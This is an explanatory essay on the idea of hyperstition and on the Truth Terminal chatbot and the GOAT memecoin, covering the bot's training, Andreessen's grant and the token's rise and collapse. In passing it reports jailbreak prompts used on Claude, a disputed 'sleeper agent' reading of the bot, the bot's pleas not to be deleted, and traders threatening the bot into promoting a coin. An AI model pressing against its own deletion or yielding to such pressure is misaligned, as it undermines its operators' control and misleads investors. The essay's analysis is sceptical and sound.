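# Hyperstition in AI-agent and crypto culture: Truth Terminal and the GOAT memecoin

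## What is hyperstition, and how did it reach AI and crypto circles?

Hyperstition is a 1990s term for a fiction or idea that helps make itself real by changing what people do. Newcomers today are likely to meet the word through Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). GOAT is a memecoin, a crypto token based on a joke or trend, and its price depends on attention. An anonymous person launched it in October 2024, inspired by posts by Truth Terminal, a text-generating AI with its own X account.

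The word "hyperstition" comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru, a group that formed around the philosophers Sadie Plant and Nick Land at the University of Warwick in England. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, put its active years at roughly 1993 to 2003. In a 1998 statement, reprinted in *Ccru Writings 1997–2003* (Ccru, 2015), the group wrote that it "retrochronically triggers itself from October 1995" and that, according to the university, it does not exist, never has and never will.

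Many members had left cultural studies because they disliked its habit of speaking on behalf of popular culture. They wanted to theorise alongside popular culture, and mixed the philosophy of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari with jungle and techno music, William Gibson's cyberpunk novels and H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. By 2001 they were describing their basic tool as a hybrid of pulp theory and fiction, which they also called "hyperstition". Their texts deliberately mix argument with invention, so a reader looking for a definition will find both.

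Sources disagree even about where the word comes from. Martel (2021), in a University of Chicago dissertation on hyperstition, derives it from "hyper" and "superstition", while the art theorists Avanessian and Hennig derive it from "hype" and "superstition".

### The definition, part by part

The Ccru's glossary entry runs to two dense sentences, and the group's website split much the same wording into four parts.

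In the first part, hyperstition is an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", where "effective" means having effects. An idea circulates, people act on it, and their actions produce what it described. This causal claim can be tested, at least in principle, by asking whether the thing would have come about if nobody had spread the idea.

The second part describes a fictional quantity that works as a "time-travelling" device. Taken literally, this means that a future event acts on the past to arrange its own causes, which is occult fiction. A more sober reading is that people act now on a picture of the future, and this present picture causes what the future event seems to cause. On that reading, the second part repeats the causal claim of the first and adds only that the fiction concerns something yet to come.

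The third part, "coincidence intensifier", is harder to classify. It would be reasonable if it meant only that people who take up a story tend to notice events that match it, and may stage more of them. But the Ccru claimed more than that. Land treated coincidences as traces of an alien order of time, which nothing supports.

The last part is a "call to the Old Ones", a name taken from Lovecraft's ancient monsters. The glossary describes them as bacterial powers returning half a billion years after oxygen poisoned the planet. This part is horror fiction and contains no causal claim that anyone could check.

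Ccru's *Lemurian Time War* gives a looser definition, "fictions that make themselves real". The text purports to pass on the testimony of an informant, William Kaye, about a secret war over time. As evidence, Kaye claims that a story the novelist William Burroughs published in 1987 had influenced a pirate three centuries earlier. The narrators say they find much of this extremely implausible. Presenting the definition inside a hoax that its own narrators doubt helps show that a story can carry a working idea to people who do not believe the story.

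The text calls this attitude "positive unbelief", which means engaging with a version of reality for practical purposes without committing to its truth. Ccru insisted on "degrees of realization", because a fiction that has become fact differs from one that has not, and so rejected the view that nothing is real, with which positive unbelief is easily confused. The 2001 statement took the idea to an extreme, declaring that a universe, a religion and a hoax do not differ in principle, since all are practical fictions and none deserves belief.

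### Land on markets and confidence

The group was thinking about financial markets from early on. A mock review in Ccru's collection likens the American stock-market bubble of the time to the rites of an imaginary cult, and notes that Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, preferred to call it "irrational exuberance".

Land put the connection more plainly in an interview with Delphi Carstens, who was writing a doctoral thesis on hyperstition. *Delphi Carstens Hyperstition Tedx* (Carstens, 2013) reproduces the interview, which Pilled Texts' *How Belief Shapes the Market* dates to 2009. Land describes hyperstition as a positive feedback circuit that includes culture as a component, and in which each turn strengthens the next. In his account, a superstition is merely a false belief, whereas a hyperstition helps to cause the reality it describes. He considers capitalist economies especially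 sensitive to this effect because confidence strengthens them and a loss of confidence weakens them.

Land gives two examples. Cyberspace began as a fictional idea and attracted investment that turned it into a technology. Jerusalem acquired a special place in world history because believers who expected it to have one invested politically and culturally in the city. Land gives no evidence of how much the fiction contributed in either case. Engineers were linking computers together before Gibson wrote about cyberspace, so his novels could at most have changed how fast the money came and what it paid for. Land also concedes that a lie turns into a truth only under "favorable" circumstances, whose nature "requires further investigation". Those circumstances are most of what a theory would need to specify, because without them one can only pick out successful fictions afterwards and overlook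 the many that came to nothing.

### Merton's bank and Soros's loop

Sociologists had called part of this a self-fulfilling prophecy some fifty years earlier. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined it as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which makes the false conception come true. The standard illustration is his parable of the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Some depositors believe it and withdraw their money. Others see the queue, take it as evidence and join it. No bank can repay everyone at once, so this one fails, and the people who spread the rumour cite the failure as proof that they were right all along.

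Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reduces the pattern to steps:

1. X believes that Y is p (a depositor believes that the bank is insolvent).
2. X therefore does b (the depositor withdraws money).
3. Because of b, Y becomes p (the bank becomes insolvent).

With many depositors, the first two steps repeat, and each withdrawal makes the next person more likely to believe. The test is whether Y would have turned out differently if X had believed something else. Biggs adds a condition that Merton left implicit, which is that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand the sequence and think their belief merely reflected the facts. This condition excludes driving on the left in Britain, because every driver there knows that the practice depends on what other drivers expect.

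An investment bubble develops in a similar way but ends differently. Early investors believe that a scheme pays high returns, later investors' money provides those returns, and the payments attract still more investors. The belief is true for a while, but it proves false when the scheme fails, whereas the failure of Merton's bank confirmed its depositors' fears.

The investor George Soros uses the word reflexivity for something broader. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) writes that people try both to understand the world and to change it, and that each activity interferes with the other. Whether it is raining does not depend on what anyone thinks, but saying "I love you" affects the listener, whose response may alter the speaker's feelings and so the truth of the statement. Views and events influence each other, but neither fully determines the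 other. The loop can start from either side, and it need not end where anyone predicted. Blockworks, a crypto news company, quotes Soros as saying that a bubble reinforces itself up to a climax and then reinforces itself in the opposite direction.

Soros names Merton as a forerunner, and the ideas overlap. Hyperstition differs mainly in dropping the misunderstanding that Biggs requires. Merton's depositors take the rumour as fact, whereas someone with positive unbelief knows the story is fiction and acts on it anyway. A person might, for example, buy a joke token knowing that its price depends on other people buying it.

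The Ccru's idea of hyperstition also draws attention to the story itself and how it spreads. *Reflexivity unpacked*, a paper on Soros's theory, argues that Soros largely ignores the part that shared narratives and mental models play in forming bubbles.

The obvious objection is that all this adds only style. Even Gitcoin's *Hyperstitions*, an essay by crypto writers sympathetic to the word, says the process "is not magic" and credits Merton, Soros and the economist Robert Shiller's work on economic narratives. In *r/whitehousebets*, Danco (2021) used reflexivity alone to explain the "meme stock" surge of January 2021, when amateur traders bid up shares together online. Shanahan and Singler cite a similar judgement by Egil Asprem, a scholar of esotericism, on the "meme magic" of the 2016 US election, in which Donald Trump's online supporters mixed cartoon frogs with occult vocabulary. Asprem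 found "textbook information warfare" beneath the supernatural veneer.

The objection succeeds completely against the time loop and the Old Ones. The magazine 421 contrasts a bank run, where the rumour comes before the real run, with a hyperstition, which supposedly loops back to bring about its own origin, like the killer machine in *The Terminator*. That loop is the biggest difference between the Ccru's idea and Merton's, and there is no evidence for it. Knowing participation is also a real difference from Merton, but social scientists already accounted for it in conventions such as driving on one side of the road. The term is still a convenient name for cases where someone spreads an open fiction and people make it come true without having to believe it, though it does not help anyone predict which fictions will catch on.

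### Who took the word up in the 2020s

The word had never quite disappeared. Carstens gave a TEDx talk on it in Cape Town in 2012, and Martel's December 2021 dissertation has a chapter called "What Was Hyperstition?" The livelier uses came from outside universities.

One group was the accelerationists, who want technological progress to speed up in the hope of transforming present society or breaking it. Land is a founding figure for them. They overlap online with hobbyists and researchers who experiment with language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It produces sentences by repeatedly choosing a word and adding it to the text. Prompting steers a model through the text it is given, while fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a chosen body of text.

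Shanahan and Singler report that members of these communities often appeal to hyperstition. Their main case is the pseudonymous Janus, known for drawing strange, visionary writing out of Anthropic's model Claude. However, the long post by Janus that they reproduce does not contain the word, and they offer the hyperstitional reading as one interpretation among others.

Their strongest evidence comes from Shanahan's own experiments with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The first conversation ran to 43,000 words over 49 turns, the second to 14,000 words over 38. Shanahan opened each with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model past its maker's restrictions. In one, Shanahan asked the model to whisper so that nobody would see; in the other, to pose as a computer with godlike powers, an idea adapted from a prompt by Karan Malhotra, the founder of the AI company Nous Research. In the last third of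 the longer conversation, Shanahan raised the subject of hyperstition. The model produced a fluent summary of the Ccru, then text suggesting that science fiction about AI, from Karel Čapek's robots onwards, might itself be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The exchange shows that by early 2024 the training text contained enough about the word and its history for a model to elaborate on them at length. It does not show a model arriving at the theme unaided, since Shanahan introduced it. Some people in these circles hope to use the effect deliberately by publishing kindly stories about AI for future models to train on.

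On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, the word has a much simpler meaning. An undated glossary page defines a hyperstition as "a self-fulfilling belief". It takes two examples from the blogger Scott Alexander, the bank run again and the claim that Dogecoin is a great short-term investment, which comes true if everyone believes it. The page expresses the idea as □P→P, meaning that if a reasoner believes P (□P), then P is true. It adds that reasoners who satisfy Löb's theorem, a result in logic, believe every hyperstition about themselves. Under the theorem, a reasoner who believes □P→P will also come to believe P.

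That page doesn't mention the Ccru, fiction or unbelief. It explains hyperstition entirely through belief, which nearly reverses the original idea. But another post on the same forum, *Lemurian Time War by Ccru*, is by someone who had read the group's work and was startled by how familiar it felt. A person who uses the word may therefore have the Ccru's whole occult framework in mind, or may never have heard of it.

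Crypto writers mostly wanted hyperstition to explain prices. In late November 2024, Blockworks' newsletter piece *Memecoins take a dark turn* said that Richard Dawkins's theory of memes explains how a joke spreads, and that Land may explain how a joke with a price attached changes the world. It quotes lines found in the Carstens interview and credits Land alone with coining the term. Its examples are loose. One is a token named after a squirrel, which "seemed to galvanize support" for Trump just before the 2024 election. The piece offers no evidence that the token moved any votes. It also quotes a study of Zerebro, another memecoin, which credits "hyperstition-driven content generation by autonomous AI" with the power to shape markets. Such software is usually called an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by posting or paying.

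Gitcoin's essay uses the word even more broadly, in a sense that would cover almost any successful business plan. It calls Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, the "canonical hyperstition" because a 2013 paper described a "world computer" before anyone had built it.

In a November 2024 academic paper, Shanahan and Singler called GOAT "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition" and noted that its market capitalisation had passed $500 million in little more than a week. Market capitalisation is the latest price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens. If a billion tokens exist and the most recent one sold for 50 cents, the market capitalisation is $500 million, however little money buyers have paid in.

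## How was Truth Terminal made, and what did Marc Andreessen fund?

Andy Ayrey, a designer and consultant from New Zealand, built Truth Terminal during the first half of 2024. He had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and wrote a half-serious paper about a joke religion that came out of one conversation. He then fine-tuned a different model on material from these experiments and gave it an account on X. Within weeks, the investor Marc Andreessen came across the account and sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

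### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, according to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet memes. Ayrey soon began talking to Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's developer tools. Pirate Wires, a technology publication that later interviewed Ayrey, describes long chats about consciousness, sex and vanishing into the void. Ayrey pushed a little further with each message, and the replies grew stranger.

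To free up his evenings, Ayrey automated the process. A script passed one copy of Claude's output to a second copy as if a user had typed it, then passed the answer back, in an endless loop. Ayrey had prompted one copy with extensive talk of self-awareness. The other was given a prompt, then popular among hobbyists, telling it to pretend to be a computer, much as in one of Shanahan's experiments. Ayrey put the results on a website, the Infinite Backrooms, and announced it on 19 March. On 1 April, Carrigan (2024) wrote in *The mad dreams of an electric mind* that someone had finally done "the thing I've spent months obsessing about".

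Ayrey steered Claude by prompting alone, partly with the help of other copies of Claude, and never changed the model itself. Some retellings say he fine-tuned it on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for crude humour, but Anthropic had not released the model's files.

The site eventually held about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in roughly a third of them, by his own estimate, the two copies drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. They acted out dissolving into nothing, or tried to "fuse" and finish each other's sentences. Other people saw the pattern too, including Janus, who pointed out recurring themes on the day Ayrey announced the site.

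Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that Claude may lean slightly towards spiritual subjects, too slightly to notice in a single answer. When two copies talk, each reply becomes the starting point for the next, so a slightly mystical reply draws a more mystical one, and nobody changes the subject. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) reported that, a year after the Backrooms opened, Anthropic wrote about "spiritual bliss" in the system card, or safety and testing report, for a later model, Claude Opus 4. Ayrey's setup therefore probably exaggerated a tendency that Claude already had.

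### The Goatse Gospel

The mock religion was a much rarer result. Goatse is a shock image, online since 1999, of a naked man stretching open his anus. In one of the 9,000 conversations, the two copies of Claude wrote scripture in which seeing and understanding the image brings insight into the nature of existence. The Goatse Gospel includes the line "The profane is the sacred, the sacred profane".

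Ayrey recognised the style at once, and compared it to internet movements whose members profess an absurd belief with a straight face. He thought it "quite a sticky meme", and he and his friends on X made it a running joke. Their interest matters to any claim that AI systems started a religion, because the text would have stayed one odd transcript among thousands if nobody had picked it out.

Ayrey next wrote a paper about religions generated by large language models (LLMs), which he called "LLMtheism". Another copy of Claude, which had taken no part in the Backrooms conversations, helped him draft it, and the Goatse Gospel was the case study. Ayrey later called the result "a shitpost of a research paper", meaning a deliberately silly one. Like the Ccru's writings, it mixed theory and invention. It also gave the joke a tidy, explanatory form that was well suited to training another model.

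### What went into the model

Truth Terminal runs on a version of Llama, Meta's family of models that anyone can download and modify. Ayrey chose one with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. The original model cannot have been Llama 3.1, which some reports specify, because Meta released it on 23 July 2024, five weeks after Truth Terminal's first post. Llama 3 would fit, since the podcast index My Podcast Data lists an episode from 21 April 2024 that already discusses its 70-billion-parameter version. Ayrey may have moved to 3.1 later, which would explain why reports from the autumn mention it.

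The training text is less certain, but according to a reconstruction on LessWrong, Ayrey fine-tuned the model on about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations and on the LLMtheism paper.

Ayrey told Pirate Wires a different story. He had wanted an AI clone of himself that could talk to Claude forever, so he gathered his own side of their chats. Because of a coding error, the messages that had made Claude refuse appeared far too often in the training data. An example that appears ten times in fine-tuning has about ten times the influence of one that appears once, so the model learned mainly from Ayrey at his most provocative. Instead of a curious, reflective copy, he got something closer to his teenage self, who had grown up on crude internet forums.

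In Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, Ayrey likewise spoke of a "corruption" of his chats and put the data at "maybe 500 megabytes". That seems too much text for 500 conversations. At about six characters a word, 500 megabytes of English is some 80 million words, or more than 160,000 per conversation, nearly four times the length of Shanahan's longer conversation with Claude. Someone may have confused the two numbers, or the megabytes may include duplicates and computer logs.

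Andreessen gave another list of the training data, to which he believed Ayrey had added the complete philosophical works of Nick Land and writing by media theorists such as Marshall McLuhan and Jean Baudrillard. If so, the model was trained on the work of one of the people who developed the idea of hyperstition. But Andreessen was only relaying his understanding, and Ayrey's own descriptions of the data do not mention Land.

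Ayrey is the best witness because he did the training, though he told the story of the coding error months later and played it for laughs. Both versions could also be partly true. In October 2024 Ayrey posted that the joke religion had been "ensouled" in the model through his paper, which agrees with LessWrong about the paper and doesn't rule out the chats. The Goatse theme is present in both versions, since Pirate Wires gives a request for Goatse memes as an example of what Claude had refused.

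### Who wrote the posts

Truth Terminal's first post on X, on 17 June 2024, read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". Know Your Meme's *Truth-terminal* preserves the post, so that date is more reliable than Ayrey's later recollection of opening the account in July.

The model could not use X directly. It produced text that included a simple command to post, and separate software carried out the command. The software also added some of the model's earlier posts, and the replies to them, to the text from which the model continued. Followers could therefore influence what it wrote next without anyone retraining it.

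Ayrey screened the model's posts before the public saw them. In mid-July he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". He told Agnew that his routine involved selecting branches, finding the salient parts and creating completions. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, so an operator can generate several continuations, keep the most promising one and repeat the process from there. With five alternatives at each of four points, the operator is choosing among 625 possible texts. The final text therefore reflects the operator's taste, even though the model wrote every word.

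This explains why descriptions of the account differ so much. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, an entry in a crypto encyclopaedia from October 2024, says the chatbot generates its content "without human involvement", and reports Ayrey's assurance that it wrote its tweets without his intervention. That is a fair description of how the tweets were drafted, but not of how the account was run, because Ayrey filtered what it posted. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, a sceptical report from a crypto news site, pointed out that he could also change the code or shut it down. The filtering continued after the first summer, and in 2025 Ayrey was still talking about "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

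Ayrey did not see himself as simply the author. When he first switched the model on, it produced text about not wanting him to delete it, and he decided to play a gullible researcher whom the machine talks into doing its bidding. He told Agnew that its humour really had persuaded him to act on its behalf, and that he could not say whether the "agent" was the model, the bot or the ideas themselves. The pleas not to be deleted led Ayrey to build the model more tools, but they are poor evidence of a wish to survive, because a model that has learned from chats about machine consciousness will readily produce such text.

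### Was the turn to Goatse a hidden behaviour?

For its first two and a half weeks, the account posted jokes and musings without mentioning Goatse. On 5 July it announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to a 4chan board, and later that day it used the words "goat" and "shit". It first mentioned Goatse early on 8 July, replying to a user's question about "deep shitposts". From then on, the "Goatse Singularity" was its declared mission. Know Your Meme dates the first mention to 7 July, which a time zone difference would explain.

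The LessWrong reconstruction treats this sequence as an example of a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger changes its behaviour. It suggests that the trigger was related to 4chan. The term "sleeper agent" comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to change its behaviour when a cue appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. They can then compare many runs with and without the cue.

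The claim about Truth Terminal has no comparable support. It rests on a single sequence of public posts, and the supposed trigger is itself something the model wrote. A language model can write about reading 4chan without having access to it.

Ayrey's recollection is even stronger evidence against it. He told Pirate Wires that the model had "a penchant for the goatse gospels" as soon as he turned it on, before it had an account. If he is right, the behaviour was never dormant and was only absent from the public posts. The first mention also included the phrase "goatse_gospels", which comes from Ayrey's Backrooms material. A model that had only picked up old 4chan jokes would not have been particularly likely to mention gospels.

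A simpler explanation is that the theme was in the training data and eventually came up. If one post in fifty touched on Goatse, there would still be about a 36% chance of fifty posts in a row without it. Ayrey's choices may have kept it out of the posts for longer. Once the word had appeared, the software fed it back to the model along with users' reactions, which made another mention more likely. On 8 July the account also began corresponding with a famous person, and Goatse was among the things they discussed.

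### Fifty thousand dollars in bitcoin

Andreessen helped create one of the first popular web browsers and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large venture capital firm. He sits on the board of Meta, which makes Llama. On 8 July 2024, Ayrey posted an image of the model's text about how it would spend $5 million. Andreessen shared it with the words "FREE @truth_terminal", and the two accounts began to bargain in public.

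Truth Terminal posted requests for money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". Its plans included making a film about the Goatse Singularity and launching a cryptocurrency. It posted that "marc and I are having a conversation about buying me and releasing me", and added that it intended to make fart jokes, write poetry and contemplate the singularity. Andreessen offered a one-time grant of $50,000, and the account accepted on condition that it could keep to those goals. The money went to a bitcoin wallet whose address the account had posted. Protos dates the transfer to 9 July.

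By the next day the story was spreading on X. In October the popular account AISafetyMemes said Andreessen had sent the money to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild", a line the Daily Dot quoted.

Andreessen gave his account on a podcast with his business partner, which their firm published as *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) has a fuller text, but it is an edited transcript that has apparently been translated into Chinese and back. It renders Goatse as "gochi" and Janus as "Janice", and sometimes seems to attribute remarks to the wrong speaker, so it is more reliable for the gist than for the exact wording.

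In that transcript, Andreessen calls the payment an unconditional research grant, so he asked for no ownership and no particular result. He had thought of sending a term sheet, which sets out the conditions of an investment, but decided against investing in a random bot without a coherent business plan. He also acknowledged that giving money to the bot in practice meant giving it to Ayrey.

Andreessen had wondered whether Ayrey was a comic genius who wrote the jokes himself and passed them off as the model's. He messaged Ayrey privately, received long records of conversations with the model, and became convinced that it did produce this kind of text. Such records could show whether a machine had drafted the jokes, but not how many weaker drafts Ayrey had rejected. This checking can't all have come before the grant, because Andreessen remembered a few months of private messages and the account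 was only three weeks old on 8 July. He also said in October that the account had been active for eight or nine months, which was about twice its actual age.

One detail of his account comes close to hyperstition. The model had produced text about owning a bitcoin wallet when it had none, and Ayrey responded by setting one up. After the grant arrived, the model produced text about being unable to make pictures. It "paid" Ayrey $1,000 to connect it to an image generator, which left $49,000. But Ayrey controlled the wallet, as he confirmed that October, so he was paying himself at the suggestion of a program he ran. Arkham (2024), a blockchain analysis company, also noted that the bot had relied on people to set up its wallet.

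According to the firm's summary of the podcast, the funding "sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token". But in the LessWrong chronology, a cryptocurrency was already among the plans that Andreessen read before making his offer, though the money was not for that purpose. GOAT appeared three months later, and Andreessen has denied owning any or having any connection to it.

Protos called the popular version of the story "fake news", arguing that Andreessen knew he was donating to Ayrey and that both men were playing up the bot's independence as a joke. In his own remarks, Andreessen largely conceded that he was giving the money to Ayrey. Protos overstated its case only in saying that a venture capitalist "invested" in a human, since Andreessen received nothing in return. The model did generate its side of the bargaining, but if nothing was posted unsupervised, Ayrey approved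 those posts, and he was also the person who would hold the money. There is no sign that he tricked Andreessen, who was in on the joke, but the deal does not show that an AI system raised funds by itself.

Andreessen's firm later supported Ayrey in a more conventional way, through its grants for open-source AI. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced the third round on 26 June 2025, describing the grants as "grant funding (not an investment)". The other recipients included Janus and the teams behind two well-known tests of AI ability, SWE-Bench and ARC Prize. The announcement gives no amounts. It lists Ayrey as "Andy Ayrey (@truth_terminal)" and describes the work as "exploring AI autonomy and cultural influence through semi-autonomous agents", whereas the firm's podcast page had called Truth Terminal "an autonomous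 chatbot" eight months earlier.

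## How did GOAT pass $1 billion, and did a prophecy fulfil itself?

For three months after Andreessen's grant, Truth Terminal kept posting about the Goatse Singularity. It mentioned plans for a token only once, in a post about launching one called $TRUTH. Somebody else launched GOAT, the coin that made the account famous.

### The night of 10 October 2024

At 22:11 on 10 October, the account posted an idea for a "new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus, which would fulfil "the prophecies of the ancient memeers". The post included a vow to keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence". At 23:17 an X user who followed crypto linked a new token of that name to Truth Terminal.

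An anonymous person had issued the token through Pump.fun, a website that lets anyone create a coin on the Solana blockchain. According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin*, this cost less than $2. Several users replied to the bot's post with the token's address and the words "Manifestation complete". Unchained, a crypto news site, reported that the token appeared "a few hours" after the post, but the link at 23:17 shows that the issuer took no more than 66 minutes.

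At 01:16 Ayrey told Truth Terminal that it had apparently "goaded the degens" (reckless crypto traders' name for themselves) into making a coin, and asked whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. The bot endorsed it at 01:28 and encouraged the traders to build a "goatse metaverse", where it would buy a virtual house. Another post, dated 11 October, reads "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana".

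Ayrey has said that he sampled several answers before approving this one. If nine in ten favoured the token, he was confirming what the model tended to produce, but if only one in ten did, he was picking the answer he preferred. Outsiders would need to see the discarded answers to know which he did.

Over the next few days, a simpler story spread that an AI had launched its own cryptocurrency. The issuer had encouraged this story by describing GOAT on Pump.fun as "the first meme created by @Truth_Terminal". Protos corrected it within the week, reporting Ayrey's statement that neither he nor the bot had created the token. Horowitz and Andreessen also credit "an anonymous developer".

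Some people had already traded on the false version. DL News' *The mysterious AI memecoin GOAT soars 57%* quotes Arthur Hayes, founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, who "immediately aped in" (trader slang for buying in a hurry) when he heard about "an AI launching its own memecoin and religion".

### The rise and fall of the price

The price began to climb before Truth Terminal endorsed the token. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* lists a low of $0.0000195 on launch day, which values the full supply of about one billion tokens at $19,500. CoinDesk puts the valuation at just over $1.8 million before Truth Terminal started posting about the token. Buyers responding to the vow, the replies and each other's purchases had therefore pushed the price up about ninetyfold. After the endorsement, the valuation rose more than 160-fold, to about $300 million on 16 October.

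Other events also drew attention to GOAT that week. Posts about a soon-to-be AI millionaire went viral when the token's valuation was around $150 million. Andreessen brought it more publicity by publicly denying that he owned any. Ansem, a well-known memecoin trader, replied by asking whether Andreessen understood how high crypto people could push the price of such tokens.

GOAT peaked five weeks after its launch. CoinMarketCap dates the peak to 17 November 2024, at $1.36 a token, or a market value of about $1.36 billion. Pirate Wires gives $1.3 billion. Memecoins in general were doing well at the time. Dogecoin had reached almost $60 billion after Elon Musk announced a government agency called DOGE. Some of GOAT's November gains may therefore have had little to do with Truth Terminal.

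GOAT then lost most of its market value. MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart* lists it at just under $80 million in September 2025. Walen (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)*, reported $19.49 million for 25 September 2026, almost 99% below the peak. CoinGecko's undated page, *Goatseus Maximus*, lists about $14 million.

| Date | Valuation | Source |
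|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, lowest price | about $19,500 | CoinMarketCap |
| Before the bot posted about the token | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| 14 October 2024 | over $150 million | Protos |
| 15 October 2024 | $225 million | Protos |
| 16 October 2024, early high | $346 million | Unchained |
| Within a week of launch | $268 million | Unchained |
| 17 November 2024, peak | about $1.36 billion | CoinMarketCap |
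| 4 September 2025 | $78.8 million | MarketBeat |
| 25 September 2026 | $19.5 million | Walen |

### Why a valuation is not money paid in

GOAT's $1.36 billion valuation applies the latest price even to tokens that did not change hands, so it is not the total buyers paid. When few tokens are for sale, a modest purchase can raise the valuation enormously.

On the exchanges where a coin like GOAT first trades, buyers usually deal with a pool instead of another person. The pool holds tokens and money, and a formula sets the price. The simplest formula keeps the number of tokens times the number of dollars the same after every trade, ignoring fees.

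Suppose that an invented coin has a supply of one billion, and that its pool holds 100 million tokens and $1 million. The price is the dollars divided by the tokens, or $0.01, so the coin's valuation is $10 million. Someone now pays in another $1 million:

- The pool holds $2 million, twice as much as before.
- To keep the product the same, its tokens must halve to 50 million. The buyer receives the other 50 million.
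- The new price is $2 million divided by 50 million tokens, or $0.04.
- The valuation is one billion times $0.04, or $40 million.

A $1 million purchase has added $30 million to the valuation. The 900 million tokens already outside the pool have quadrupled in value on paper, though nobody traded them.

Selling works the same way in reverse. A holder's 100 million tokens are worth $4 million at the current price. If the holder sells them all to the pool, its tokens rise to 150 million, so its dollars must fall to about $667,000. The seller receives only $1.33 million, and the valuation drops to about $4.4 million, so the next seller gets much less.

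GOAT's real pools were also small relative to its valuation. Unchained reported that the two main pools had combined liquidity of just over $5.6 million when GOAT was valued at about $268 million. Pools of this type hold equal values of their two assets, so if the $5.6 million counts both, as such figures usually do, only about $2.8 million, or roughly 1% of the valuation, was in SOL, Solana's own currency.

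Holders could sell elsewhere, and new buyers kept adding money to the pools. Unchained reported $120 million of trading in 24 hours, but trading volume counts a token again each time it changes hands, so it does not measure the money paid in either. The net amount people put into GOAT was probably a small fraction of its peak valuation, although it is impossible to tell from these figures how small.

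### Gifts, Fartcoin and a hack

Truth Terminal became rich mainly because strangers gave it tokens, not by investing Andreessen's bitcoin. On 12 October its wallet received more than 1.9 million GOAT, which were worth about $526,000 a few days later, when it had still sold none. Promoters of other coins sent it hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of their own tokens, hoping it would promote those coins as it had GOAT. An October newsletter from Blockworks valued the whole wallet at more than $500,000.

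Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline from later that month, estimated that Ayrey's wallet and the bot's wallet together held about 0.3% of all GOAT, and described those holdings as entirely gifts. Ayrey said he kept his holdings low so that greed would not distort his incentives.

Estimates of the fortune vary because they use different dates and sometimes combine the two wallets. At the November peak, the gift of 12 October would have been worth about $2.6 million, and the whole 0.3%, some three million tokens, about $4 million. Much larger figures of $40 million, $50 million and $66 million have circulated. A GOAT holding of this size is too small to account for them, so most of the value would have to come from other donated coins, priced at a high point. Selling those coins, like selling the GOAT, could have brought in far less than their paper value. At the September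 2026 price, the original 1.9 million GOAT is worth about $37,000.

A language model cannot own property, so Ayrey held the tokens on the bot's behalf. In January 2025, according to Pirate Wires, he set up a foundation whose human custodians help the bot enter into contracts.

GOAT's success inspired thousands of other coins in the bot's honour, some from fans and some from scammers. Their promoters sent tokens to the bot's wallet and messages to its account, but Pirate Wires names only one coin for which this worked. Fartcoin was inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, but was based on a fart joke rather than a gospel. Fortune reported that it passed $1 billion in December 2024, and it reached $2.4 billion in January, well above GOAT's peak.

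On 29 October 2024, a hacker took over Ayrey's own X account and used it to promote other coins. Ayrey later told Pirate Wires that the hacker was an Australian who was "rugging" people, or getting them to buy a coin and then selling out so that its price collapsed. He said the proceeds went to online casinos. Traders also pressured the bot itself, which once posted about a token after a user threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto.

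### Did the prophecy come true?

The fiction did come before the token. Ayrey had published the Goatse Gospel months earlier, and the post naming Goatseus Maximus also appeared first. Without that post, there would almost certainly have been no coin with that name.

This causal link is real, but it was easy to produce. The issuer risked less than $2, and by one estimate people were creating about 50,000 coins a day on Pump.fun that autumn. Many of those coins were named after whatever was popular that week. The issuer only had to think the joke might sell, whether or not they believed the prophecy. In this respect the case fits the Ccru's idea, in which people can act on a fiction they know to be fiction.

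The price depended more on belief, though seldom on belief in Goatseus Maximus. Edward Wilson, a memecoin trader, told Unchained that memecoins "are fundamentally about attention", and that GOAT attracted it by combining memecoins with AI. Speculators had reason to buy if they believed other people would buy too. Each purchase raised the price and made that belief more reasonable to the next person.

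For about five weeks, the expectation of a rising price partly fulfilled itself. But this is closer to the investment bubble described earlier than to Merton's bank, where the rumour of insolvency ended in an actual failure. An investment of $1,000 in GOAT at the peak would have been worth about $14 by late September 2026. Soros's account of booms that reverse themselves fits both the rise and the fall.

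Hayes's purchase was a different case. Hayes bought GOAT in the false belief that an AI had launched it. The purchase helped support the price, but no amount of buying could make the belief true, because an anonymous person had created the coin.

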